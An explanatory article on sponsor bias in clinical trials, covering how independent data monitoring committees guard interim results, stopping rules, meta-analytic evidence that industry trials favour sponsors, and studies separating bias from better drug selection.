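# Sponsor bias in clinical research that independent monitoring cannot block

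## What a data monitoring committee protects, and when the sponsor decides

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. Its sponsor is the company or organisation that starts the trial, takes responsibility for it and usually pays for it. Many sponsors are companies testing their own products, and their trials favour the product more often than trials that others pay for. Sponsor bias is a systematic shift of a study's results or conclusions towards the sponsor's interest.

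Medicine has a well-established safeguard against a sponsor's influence on a trial in progress. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results of each treatment group while the trial runs and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor does not see those results. This arrangement is a results firewall, a rule that keeps people with a stake in the outcome from seeing results while they can still influence the study. How much sponsor bias a firewall can stop depends on when the bias enters, and much of what shapes a trial's answer happens before the committee has results to review or after its work is over.

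### An invented trial

Suppose a company tests a new heart failure pill in a trial of 4,000 patients. A computer randomly assigns each patient to one of two groups, called arms. One arm takes the new pill, and the other takes the comparator, the treatment the company has chosen to measure its pill against. In this trial the comparator is an older pill at a fixed dose, but the company could have chosen a placebo. Because the assignment is random, the two arms should start out much alike in age, severity of illness and everything else. If they later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the pills are the likely reason.

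The company must also choose an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. Here, it is admission to hospital for heart failure, or death, within two years. The two pills look identical, so neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. This blinding stops hopes about the new pill from affecting how people report symptoms or record events.

The trial protocol sets out who may enrol, what dose they take, how many patients the trial needs and what the endpoint is. The statistical analysis plan sets out how the company will analyse the data, including which test it will use and how it will account for patients who drop out. Ideally the company completes the analysis plan before unblinding, when someone reveals which treatment each group received.

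Recruitment and follow-up take years, so the data arrive gradually. Any comparison between the arms before the trial ends is an interim result. Someone has to look at interim results in case the new pill is killing people, but those best placed to look are also those who most want the pill to work.

### How the committee does its job

In 1967 an outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a formal committee review a trial's interim data, reasoning that people close to the trial could not be fully objective about them. Companies began using these committees more widely in their trials in the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recounts this history in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which also describes how a committee should work. FDA rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that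 enrol patients without their consent, but the agency strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm.

The sponsor, or a steering committee that helps run the trial, appoints the data monitoring committee. Most members are clinicians who know the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. A charter lists the questions the committee will address, the data it will receive, when it will meet, who may attend and which recommendations it can make. The sponsor and the committee should agree on the charter before the first interim analysis, and preferably before any patient enrols.

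Next, an independent statistician who is not a committee member prepares a report showing the accumulating data separately for each arm. The FDA treats data as unblinded once anyone reviews them by group, even if the groups are labeled only A and B. Even in trials without blinding, where each doctor knows what the local patients are taking, only the committee and its statistician receive the summary comparison across all hospitals.

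The meeting has two parts. The sponsor may attend the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts, late paperwork and other matters that do not reveal how the arms compare. The sponsor then leaves, and the members and the statistician review benefits and harms by arm in the closed session. They need to see both because a rise in bleeding may be acceptable if the drug halves deaths but not if it has no benefit.

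Finally, the committee advises the sponsor, usually to continue the trial as planned, and the FDA accepts a one-sentence report saying so. If the committee recommends a change, it should share only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision.

All this is recommended practice, and the 2024 text is still a draft. In July 2026 the FDA said on its website that the text was neither final nor in effect. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list of its drug centre's guidances that runs to 20 October 2026. The agency's final guidance on the subject is therefore still *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

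### What a sponsor could do with interim results

Without the firewall, the heart-failure company could compare the arms whenever it liked. The simplest way for it to bias the result would be to stop the trial when the new pill happened to be ahead.

If the two pills are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level will still find a difference in 5% of such trials, by chance. If the company instead tests at that level after 800, 1,600, 2,400, 3,200 and 4,000 patients, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to 14%, as Pocock (1978) reported in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if each test used a new set of patients. The actual figure is lower because each test includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results are correlated. The correlation between the test statistics at tests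 *j* and *k*, with *j* the earlier, is √(*j*/*k*), which is about 0.45 between the first and the fifth, and 0.89 between the fourth and the fifth.

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Level each look must use to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
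| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

These tests are two-sided, so about half of the false positives would favour the old pill. A company that stopped early only when the results favoured its own pill would therefore "win" roughly 7% of trials of a pill no better than its rival, compared with 2.5% using a single final test. This increase comes from stopping alone, and it grows with every extra look at the data. Pocock noted that a false positive eventually becomes certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

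Early trial results fluctuate more than most people expect. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. With 143 patients in each arm, about 41% of the planned number, one arm had 45 successes and the other 29. This gap of 11 percentage points was significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.042). At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but that was only 4.5 percentage points and no longer significant (*p* = 0.212). A sponsor with access to the interim results could have stopped the trial early and claimed that one treatment was better.

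The same thing happens with real data. Pocock took a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and worked out what five looks at the data would have shown. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients on one combination and 45% on the other. By the third, the rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. At the fifth, they were 34% and 53%. That difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but not at the 1.58% level required with five looks. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

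A monitoring plan deals with the problem by fixing in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look. The table's right-hand column shows one such rule, which applies the same stricter level at every look. Other rules save most of the 5% allowance for false positives for the end. Ciolino and colleagues explain that, with five looks, the Peto rule requires *p* below 0.001 at the first four and the ordinary 0.05 at the last, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule starts out extremely strict and relaxes to about 0.04. A newer method, alpha spending, sets how much of the allowance the trial may use as data accumulate, so the looks need not fall at exact intervals. A committee usually accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

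In a Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke, the monitoring committee worked as intended. The investigators had planned interim analyses at 25%, 50% and 75% of 690 patients. At the first, with 174 patients followed up, the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and the *p*-value of 0.004 was below the planned stopping threshold of 0.0125. The committee recommended stopping, and the investigators ended enrolment. Committees also end trials that are unlikely to show a benefit. A study of intensive glucose control after stroke stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients, with favourable outcomes in 20.5% of one arm and 21.6% of the other.

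Even a properly planned early stop can inflate the estimated benefit of a drug. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common standards, explains in its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) that such trials tend to stop when the data are extreme. In the Brazilian trial the estimate barely moved, from 2.24 to 2.28, once the investigators counted all 221 patients enrolled by then. This is weak reassurance, because most of those patients were also in the first estimate. So a committee can limit the chance of a false claim that a drug works and still leave its benefit overstated, unless the analysis allows for the early stop.

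Besides stopping the trial, an unblinded sponsor could extend it or change its main endpoint. If the new pill were slightly ahead at the planned end but short of significance, the company could enrol another 500 patients and test again. According to ICH, changing the size of a trial in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false positive rate when the final analysis ignores the change. If admissions had improved but deaths had not, the company could quietly make admissions the main endpoint. The firewall blocks all of these moves while it holds, because each depends on knowing how the arms compare.

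Researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping rules, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. Readers can then at least see how many interim analyses there were and what threshold for stopping applied at each.

The FDA is also trying out early access to trial data, and in April 2026 it announced two trials that report endpoints and other signals to the agency in real time. A commentator asked in FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* how the agency can discuss a signal with a sponsor who must stay blind. In *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*, Potter (2026) reported that Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA, doubted that near-live data would be of much use to the agency's reviewers in blinded trials. Woodcock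 pointed instead to data monitoring committees, which already review unblinded data.

### Powers and limits

During a trial, the committee can ask for analyses outside the statistical analysis plan, for example to test whether the trial still has a realistic chance of success. It can recommend new eligibility criteria if harms cluster in one kind of patient, or a lower dose if that would probably reduce the harm. It can also advise the sponsor to drop an arm or warn patients of a new risk. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded, recommends much the same. CTTI (2025) would also let committees order unplanned analyses and call extra meetings without telling the sponsor. This matters because a sudden request for more data would give the sponsor a hint about the interim results.

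The FDA says data monitoring committees "should not have a role in redesigning the trial after reviewing unblinded data". They also should not adjudicate endpoints, for example by deciding whether a patient was really admitted for heart failure. If the sponsor wants such cases judged centrally, it can set up a separate panel that does not know which treatment the patient received. CTTI lists both prohibitions too.

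These limits exist because committee members see the interim results. Even an honest member who has seen that the new pill reduces admissions but not deaths can no longer choose between those endpoints without bias. In an adaptive trial, which plans in advance for certain changes in response to its own data, the committee can recommend a change, but only from the options in the plan. If a change to the protocol is prompted by outside information, such as the results of a rival's trial, the FDA wants the sponsor or the steering committee to propose it, because they are blinded to the interim results. The firewall thus deliberately leaves the design of the trial with the party that has the most to gain from it. This is sensible for the firewall's purpose, but it means that making the committee stricter or more independent would not give it any say over the comparator.

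The committee should read the protocol before enrolment starts, but by then the sponsor has already chosen the design. CTTI recommends that members review the protocol and the analysis plan at this stage, and at the first meeting they may offer feedback on protocol issues that affect their own work. A member who thought the older pill's dose absurdly low could say so, and could refuse to serve. But the feedback CTTI has in mind concerns whether the committee can do its monitoring. This right to comment falls well short of a power to ask whether the trial's question is fair.

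### The sponsor's decisions in order

Setting out the heart-failure trial by date makes the division of labour easier to see.

| Stage | What the sponsor decides | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Before enrolment | Comparator and its dose, which patients may enrol, endpoint, size of the trial, first analysis plan, usually the committee's members | Reads the protocol, agrees the charter, may comment; no results exist yet |
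| During the trial, while the sponsor is blind | Amendments to the protocol, endpoint or analysis plan; whether to accept the committee's advice | Compares the arms, guards the interim results, recommends continuing, changing or stopping |
| After unblinding | Any analyses beyond the plan, how to interpret and word the findings, whether and where to publish | Has no further part in monitoring; hands over its minutes and reports if the sponsor or regulators need them |

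The committee is active in the middle row. In the last row, its members can say little even about what they saw, since CTTI advises that charters state what they may disclose about their deliberations once the trial is public. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial to reconstruct what the members knew, but ordinary readers of the published paper can't.

The case that monitoring leaves much sponsor bias untouched rests on three premises:

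1. Trials with industry sponsors favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.
2. Part of that difference is bias, and does not merely reflect companies' skill in picking drugs that work.
3. That bias enters through decisions on which the committee does not act.

If all three premises hold, improving the committee alone will not remove the bias, and the same reasoning would apply to AI companies that test their own models behind a results firewall. The first premise can be checked by counting. The second is harder to check, because a company that spends heavily on a trial has usually seen promising earlier results, and good judgement would also produce a high success rate. The third has to be checked one decision at a time, and the middle row of the table shows why it is not wholly true as stated.

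An independent committee gives some protection against bias in the sponsor's own decisions by keeping the comparative results from the sponsor. While blinded, the sponsor can still change its endpoint or analysis plan, but it cannot fit the change to results it has not seen. The FDA gives this as one reason for an independent committee, since the sponsor can then respond to outside information without introducing bias. ICH makes a related point about rules for changing a trial's size. If the protocol specifies in advance that the change will depend only on blinded data, others can be more confident that the comparison between arms did not influence it.

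The protection is incomplete, partly because a sponsor that can't see its own trial's results can still learn from other sources. Suppose the heart-failure company learns from a competitor's trial that pills of this type reduce admissions but not deaths, and drops death from its endpoint. It has made a favourable result more likely without seeing any comparative results from its own trial.

The sponsor can also learn a little from pooled data. Suppose it expected events in 20% of patients on the old pill, and the rate across both equal arms is 15%. The new pill's rate might be 10%, since (20 + 10)/2 = 15, or the trial may have enrolled healthier patients, with a rate of 15% in each arm. The sponsor can't tell which, so the evidence is weak, but the FDA's position that changes based on pooled data pose no threat to a trial's integrity still seems slightly overstated. The committee's advice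 also reveals something, because after four recommendations to continue, the sponsor can guess that the new pill is neither much better nor much worse than the old one.

This protection ends at unblinding. If the company has not settled its analysis plan by then, or later departs from it, it chooses among possible analyses knowing which ones favour the pill.

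## How much more often industry trials favour the sponsor

Researchers have judged whether a trial favours its sponsor by its results, its conclusions or its effect size, and the same trial can score differently on each.

A favourable result is usually a statistically significant difference in the product's favour. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) applied a rule of this kind to 192 trials comparing a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with a different statin or another medicine. They scored a main endpoint as favourable if it significantly favoured the test drug (*p* < 0.05), and as inconclusive if the difference was not significant. They counted a trial as favourable overall if at least one main endpoint was favourable and none was unfavourable.

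Whether a conclusion is favourable depends on what a trial's authors wrote. In the statin study, a conclusion was favourable only if they preferred the test drug, so "about equal" did not count. The effect size is the estimated amount of benefit, such as a fall of three percentage points in hospital admissions.

Suppose 20% of patients on the old heart-failure pill are admitted to hospital or die, against 17% on the new one. With 2,000 patients in each arm, *p* is about 0.015 and the result is favourable. With 500 in each arm and the same percentages, the effect size is still three percentage points, but *p* is about 0.22 and the result is inconclusive. If the paper on the smaller trial recommends the new pill anyway, its conclusion is favourable even though its result is not.

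Real studies show the same split. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on statins and artery disease. The experiments without industry money found larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies (95%) had conclusions favouring the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* examined network meta-analyses, which combine many trials to compare several treatments at once. It matched 25 industry-sponsored datasets with 25 others. All of the industry-sponsored ones had favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, but the effect sizes did not differ importantly.

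### The 2017 Cochrane review

The main count of how often industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor is the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues last updated in 2017. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question by a stated method.

The reviewers looked for papers that, like the statin study, had already compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors; they did not score trials themselves. They searched the medical databases MEDLINE and Embase up to February 2015, along with two other databases, reference lists and their own files, and accepted papers in any language. Two assessors screened the papers and extracted the data, and the team asked the papers' authors for unpublished figures. The search added 27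 papers to the 48 in the previous version, for a total of 75.

The reviewers then pooled risk ratios. The risk ratio is the share of industry studies with a favourable outcome divided by the same share among other studies, so 1 means no difference. Each pool has fewer than 75 papers because not every paper covered every question. The 2012 figures below come from the previous version of the review, by Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues (2012). The paper counts for that year come from *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors by Seehusen and Koren (2013).

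| Industry studies compared with others | 2012: risk ratio (95% interval) | 2017: risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.24 (1.14–1.35), 14 papers | 1.27 (1.17–1.37), 25 papers |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.31 (1.20–1.44), 21 papers | 1.34 (1.19–1.51), 29 papers |
| Favourable harms results | 1.87 (1.54–2.27), 3 papers | 1.37 (0.64–2.93), 4 papers |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.84 (0.70–1.01), 5 papers | 0.83 (0.70–0.98), 6 papers |

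In 2017 the reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate quality, on conclusions as low and on harms as very low. A moderate rating roughly means that the true figure is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. With a very low rating, the estimate is little more than a guess. The reviewers found no difference between drugs and devices in how strongly sponsorship was associated with favourable conclusions, though only four papers allowed that comparison.

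If half of other trials have favourable efficacy results, a risk ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64% of industry trials do (0.5 × 1.27), with an interval of 58.5% to 68.5%. The ratio is an average over fields with different success rates. It can't be the same in every field, because if 80% of other trials were favourable, it would imply that 102% of industry trials were.

If bias explained the whole difference, it would account for about 21% of the industry's favourable results (1 − 1/1.27), or roughly one in five. That would be a substantial distortion, but the other four would have been favourable anyway.

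The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a US workshop, misstates how much more often industry studies report significant efficacy. Its summary of a talk by Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, describes them as "about 30 times more likely" to do so, but the correct figure is about 30% more likely. According to the same summary, the efficacy analysis covered almost 3,000 studies.

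The pooled ratio may also understate how strongly results favour the sponsor when two companies' products compete, because "industry" then includes the makers of both the test drug and its rival. Seehusen and Koren report that the 2012 reviewers had three papers on this, covering 151 drug studies. In two of the papers, a trial was 4.64 times as likely to favour the test drug when that drug's maker sponsored it as when the rival's maker did (95% interval 2.08 to 10.32).

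The statin study shows how grouping all the companies together can hide this. Across all 192 trials, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry-funded trials and the rest in how often results favoured the test drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials alone, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high when the test drug's maker had funded the trial. The interval on that figure runs from 4 to 93, so the odds were clearly higher, but how much higher is very uncertain.

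The last row of the table shows that authors' conclusions matched their own results 0.83 times as often in industry studies as in other studies. If 90% of other studies had matching conclusions, for instance, about 75% of industry studies would. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.98, so the difference is only just significant, and in 2012 it was not significant. A separate Cochrane review found a similar pattern in systematic reviews. Those with financial conflicts of interest had favourable conclusions more often, but the only study that compared how often their results were favourable, covering 124 systematic reviews, found no significant difference.

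But overstated conclusions, which researchers call spin, can't fully explain the difference. Industry studies report favourable results more often than other studies, even before anyone interprets those results, and the ratio for conclusions is only slightly higher.

### Earlier and later counts

People suspected that industry trials favoured the sponsor long before researchers counted how often they did. In 1917, Torald Sollmann, who sat on the American Medical Association's drug council, warned that doctors who tested drugs for manufacturers were mostly helping with "establishing the commercial value of the article". Tom Jefferson recalls the warning in an article for the James Lind Library, a site on the history of testing treatments.

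In 2003 some of the researchers who later worked on the Cochrane reviews pooled 18 comparisons and found an odds ratio of 4.05 in favour of the sponsor. Most of the gap between that figure and the risk ratio of 1.27 comes from the choice of scale. In one of the studies behind the 2003 figure, 181 of 209 industry-funded trials (87%) had positive outcomes, against 62 of 96 others (65%). The risk ratio is therefore 1.34, while the odds ratio, which compares odds of 181 to 28 with odds of 62 to 34, is about 3.5. With the same 65% baseline, an odds ratio of 4.05 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.36. The 2003 pool also included cost-effectiveness studies, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the estimate seems to have changed much less than the difference between 4.05 and 1.27.

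The newest trials in the 2017 review are more than a decade old, but people who write standards for trials still use the review. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to what a trial protocol should contain, cites the review's figure of 1.34 for favourable conclusions. It treats effect size separately and describes that evidence as less certain. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) found no significant overall difference in effect size.

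More recent counts in particular fields are harder to interpret. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, on hand surgery, reports positive main endpoints in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference is not significant, but the ratio is 1.26, almost exactly the Cochrane figure, so these trials neither confirm the wider pattern nor count against it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those where industry shared the cost.

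### What the standard checks miss

An obvious explanation for the pattern would be that companies run sloppier trials. Reviewers can check this with a risk-of-bias tool, a list of known flaws that can distort a comparison between arms. The tools vary, but the usual items are these:

- Sequence generation: did a computer or another truly random method decide the order of assignment? Assigning patients by date of birth, for example, would be predictable.
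- Allocation concealment: could the doctor enrolling a patient find out which arm came next? A doctor who knew could hold back a frail patient until the old pill's turn.
- Blinding: did patients, doctors and those judging the outcomes know who was taking what?
- Follow-up: did many patients drop out, perhaps because one pill made them ill?
- Selective outcome reporting: did the authors leave out endpoints that they had measured?

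Industry studies did no worse than others on sequence generation, allocation concealment, follow-up or selective outcome reporting, and they did better on blinding. The 2017 Cochrane reviewers judged them at low risk of bias on blinding 1.25 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.50). In the National Academies proceedings, Bero says that the methods of drug trials seldom differ by sponsor, largely because regulations often cover those methods.

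Industry trials' stronger blinding makes their more favourable results harder to explain. In trials comparing one statin with another, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 0.28 times as high with adequate blinding as without it. If that association holds more widely, stronger blinding should have made industry results less favourable than those of other trials.

However, reviewers usually have to trust the published description of a trial's methods. Jefferson gives the example of a trial of the flu drug Tamiflu in 395 volunteers, which its authors described as double blind. The manufacturer's certificates showed that the drug and placebo capsules had caps of different colours. A reviewer who scored the published paper would have given the trial full marks for blinding.

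A larger gap is that a trial can pass every item and still be unfair. Suppose the heart-failure company gives the older pill at too low a dose. A computer assigns the patients, nobody can predict the next assignment, the pills look identical, everyone completes follow-up and the authors report every endpoint. The trial then accurately measures whether the new pill beats an inadequate dose of the old one. No item on the list covers whether that comparison was sensible. A tool that examines published trials also cannot detect the ones a company never published.

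This is why the reviewers infer a bias that standard tools do not capture. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the sources they suspect: the framing of the question; the design, conduct and analysis of the study; selective reporting; and spin. Some research teams have responded by adding sponsorship to the checklist. *Prothrombin complex concentrate versus placebo, no intervention, or other interventions*, the plan for a review of a treatment for bleeding, scores each trial for "vested interest bias" alongside the usual items.

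The argument is that industry studies have more favourable results and the familiar flaws do not explain this, so an unfamiliar flaw must. Bero told Medical Xpress that the review was "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results and conclusions, but evidence rated moderate and low quality does not support so strong a claim. The claim also overlooks causes that are not flaws, such as the possibility that companies are better at choosing which drugs to test.

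Industry sponsors may also run larger trials. If the true rates in the heart-failure example were 20% and 17%, a trial with 2,000 patients per arm would find a significant benefit about 69% of the time, and one with 500 per arm about 23% of the time. A funder who could afford the larger trial would get favourable results about three times as often from the same pill, without any bias. The count therefore supports the premise that industry trials favour the sponsor's product more often, at least for efficacy in published studies, but it can't show why.

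### Harms

For side effects and other harms, it is less certain how much more often industry studies report favourable results. In 2012 Lundh and colleagues found such results 1.87 times as often in industry studies, with a confidence interval well above 1, but they pooled only three papers covering 561 studies. Seehusen and Koren reported this to family doctors as a finding that manufacturers' studies tend to have more favourable results on harm.

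By 2017 the reviewers had four papers, the estimate had dropped to 1.37 and the interval had widened to between 0.64 and 2.93. Suppose again that half of other studies have favourable harms results. The lower limit would put industry studies at 32%, and the upper limit would put them above 100%. An extra paper normally narrows an interval, so the widening suggests that the papers' results differed. The interval is too wide to support the 2017 abstract's description of the harms results as "similar". Industry trials might understate harm much more often than other trials, or no more often.

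A monitoring committee sees the harms in each arm while a trial is running, so the patients have some protection, but readers of the published paper depend on what the sponsor and authors include. Jefferson cites a 2016 review by Golder and colleagues, which found that analysts using only published versions would have missed 43% to 100% of adverse events, with a median of 64%. Those figures compare published with unpublished accounts, not industry trials with others, and Jefferson notes that sponsorship bias is harder to study in non-commercial trials.

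## Whether the difference is bias or a better choice of drugs

Before the heart-failure company enrolled 4,000 patients, it would have tested the pill in animals and in a few hundred people, and it would probably have abandoned other pills that looked worse. If it chose well, its trials will succeed more often than a university's, even without bias. So a count of successes is not enough to support the second premise, that part of the industry's higher success rate is due to bias.

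Besides running larger trials, companies might ask different questions from public funders, which could also explain the difference without bias. A company seeking approval wants to know whether its drug works at all, so it may test the drug against a placebo in carefully chosen patients. A public funder more often wants to know which of two working drugs doctors should prescribe. Even if both trials are fair, the placebo trial will usually show the larger benefit.

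### One company's cancer trials

*Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compared the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with the NCIC Clinical Trials Group, a publicly funded academic network in Canada. In 2004 GSK settled a lawsuit with the State of New York by agreeing to post the results of all its trials online, including unpublished ones. The researchers could therefore include every late-stage trial that either organisation had completed by June 2010 and had designed to show that one cancer treatment was better than another. That makes publication bias an unlikely explanation for any difference.

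GSK's new treatments did significantly better than the comparator in 42% of comparisons, and the Canadian group's did so in 25%. Investigators judged the new treatment superior more often, in 80% of GSK's comparisons and 44% of the Canadian group's.

But the two organisations were mostly studying different things. Anti-nausea drugs made up 74% of GSK's comparisons and 17% of the Canadian group's, while survival was the main endpoint in 6% of GSK's and 48% of the Canadian group's. It is much easier to show that a drug stops vomiting than that it prolongs life. Among anti-nausea trials alone, the pooled odds ratios were almost the same, 0.52 for GSK and 0.55 for the Canadian group. For overall survival, both were 0.91. These subgroups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the results suggest that much of GSK's higher success rate came from its choice of questions.

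Trial size explains little of the difference, because GSK's median trial had 296 patients and the Canadian group's had 244. It is harder to explain why all 11 of GSK's placebo comparisons significantly favoured the new treatment, when 3 of 10 did in Canada. Djulbegovic and colleagues wondered whether GSK had used placebos when there was little doubt about the result.

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports positive main endpoints in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others, a significant difference. When the researchers separated trials with an active comparator from those with a placebo or no comparator, neither group showed a significant difference. The gaps were still 14 and 9 percentage points, however, and only 37 trials lacked industry funding. The type of comparator may explain part of the difference, but there are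 too few trials to show that it explains all of it.

### The uncertainty principle

If a sponsor can predict which treatment will win, running the trial also raises an ethical question. Under the uncertainty principle, a trial should begin only when the better treatment is unknown. Many researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines it as rational uncertainty among experts as a community, so an individual doctor may still have a hunch. Without equipoise, random assignment would give some patients a treatment that experts already believed to be worse.

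Djulbegovic, Lacevic and colleagues tested whether trials followed the principle in *The uncertainty principle and industry sponsored research* (2000). If trials begin only when it is uncertain which treatment is better, new treatments should win about as often as they lose. Trials with non-profit funding came close, splitting 53% to 47%. Trials fully or partly funded by profit-making organisations favoured the new treatment 74% to 26%. The researchers suggested that the apparent bias in industry research might come from violations of the uncertainty principle.

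The later cancer study shows the same pattern. Of GSK's 22 significant results, 21 favoured the new treatment, compared with 21 of the Canadian group's 26. Djulbegovic and colleagues also worry that patients would stop volunteering if they knew the odds. They cite research in which only 3% of people would join a trial if the new treatment had at least an 80% chance of proving better.

The cancer study describes an objection from Fries and Krishnan, who think predictable results are a sign of efficient research. A company that filters out bad drugs early spares later patients from taking them, and on this view a 50% success rate in final trials would mean the company had filtered poorly. The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody dispute the principle itself. According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, they argue that researchers do not owe trial participants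 the same duty that doctors owe patients in ordinary care.

Success rates alone can't distinguish bias from a better choice of drugs. A company could get favorable results in 74% of its trials by testing strong drugs or by choosing weak comparison treatments. A violation of equipoise doesn't make a result false either, since a drug that everyone expected to beat a placebo may really beat it. To separate good selection from bias, a researcher needs trials that test the same drug against the same comparison treatment but have different funders.

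### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different funding. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials that compared the two drugs with different funding.

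Oostrom started from two large reviews of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials with 1,215 arms. She counted an arm as sponsored if the company that made or marketed the drug had funded the trial, employed an author or released the data on its website, or if an author had declared a tie to the company. For antidepressants, she measured the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, at eight weeks where possible. For antipsychotics, she used the average improvement on a standard symptom scale.

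The comparison of paroxetine with a placebo shows how the method works. In trials where paroxetine was sponsored, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials where it was not sponsored, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points. Comparing the gaps, rather than only the response rates to the drug, accounts for the possibility that patients in one set of trials were more likely to recover whatever they took.

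This comparison is a clear illustration but weak evidence, because Oostrom's *Online Appendix* lists 29 sponsored paroxetine arms and only one unsponsored arm. The full set of 42 such comparisons is more convincing. In 31 of them, the drug did better against the same treatment when it was sponsored. Chance alone would produce about 21, although some of the comparisons share trials and so are not independent.

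To combine all the trials, Oostrom used a regression with fixed effects. Each drug gets its own baseline within each pair, so paroxetine has one baseline against a placebo and another against Prozac. The regression estimates how far a drug's results rise above its own baseline when it has a sponsor. If paroxetine is a good drug, or Prozac is a weak comparator, the baseline already includes that advantage. Pairs in which the funding never varies don't contribute to the estimate, so it uses only 348 of the 509 trials.

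Sponsored drugs appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective, relative to the placebo or the least effective arm (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.27, calculated from the standard error). The average relative efficacy was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look 49% more effective (0.17/0.35). A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to do significantly better than the other arms, compared with a base rate of 24%.

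The 49% may be too high. The placebo scores zero by definition, as does the least effective arm in a trial without a placebo, and the average of 0.35 seems to include those zeros. If so, the typical gap between a drug and what it is tested against is wider than 0.35, and sponsorship accounts for less than 49% of it.

The size of the effect also depends on which trials are included and how much weight each one gets.

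| Trials included | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) | Average relative efficacy | Effect as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Drug against placebo | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| Drug against drug | 0.12 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Pairs with at least one trial without industry funding | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Pairs with only industry-funded trials | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
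| After the drugs' approval only | 0.15 | 0.43 | 34% |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.31 | 30% |

The effect is largest, as a share of the average, where every trial has industry funding. Oostrom attributes this to each company wanting its own drug to win, while a public funder has no reason to favour either. Head-to-head statin trials fit this explanation, because their results depended heavily on which drug's maker funded them.

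Timing could produce a false sponsorship effect. A drug may win approval partly because its early trials overstated its benefit by chance. Companies fund most of the early trials, so when others test the drug later and find it less effective, the difference looks like bias. When Oostrom adjusted for years since approval, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14. Dropping trials from before approval reduced it to 0.15. Chance results in early trials probably explain some of the effect, but not most of it.

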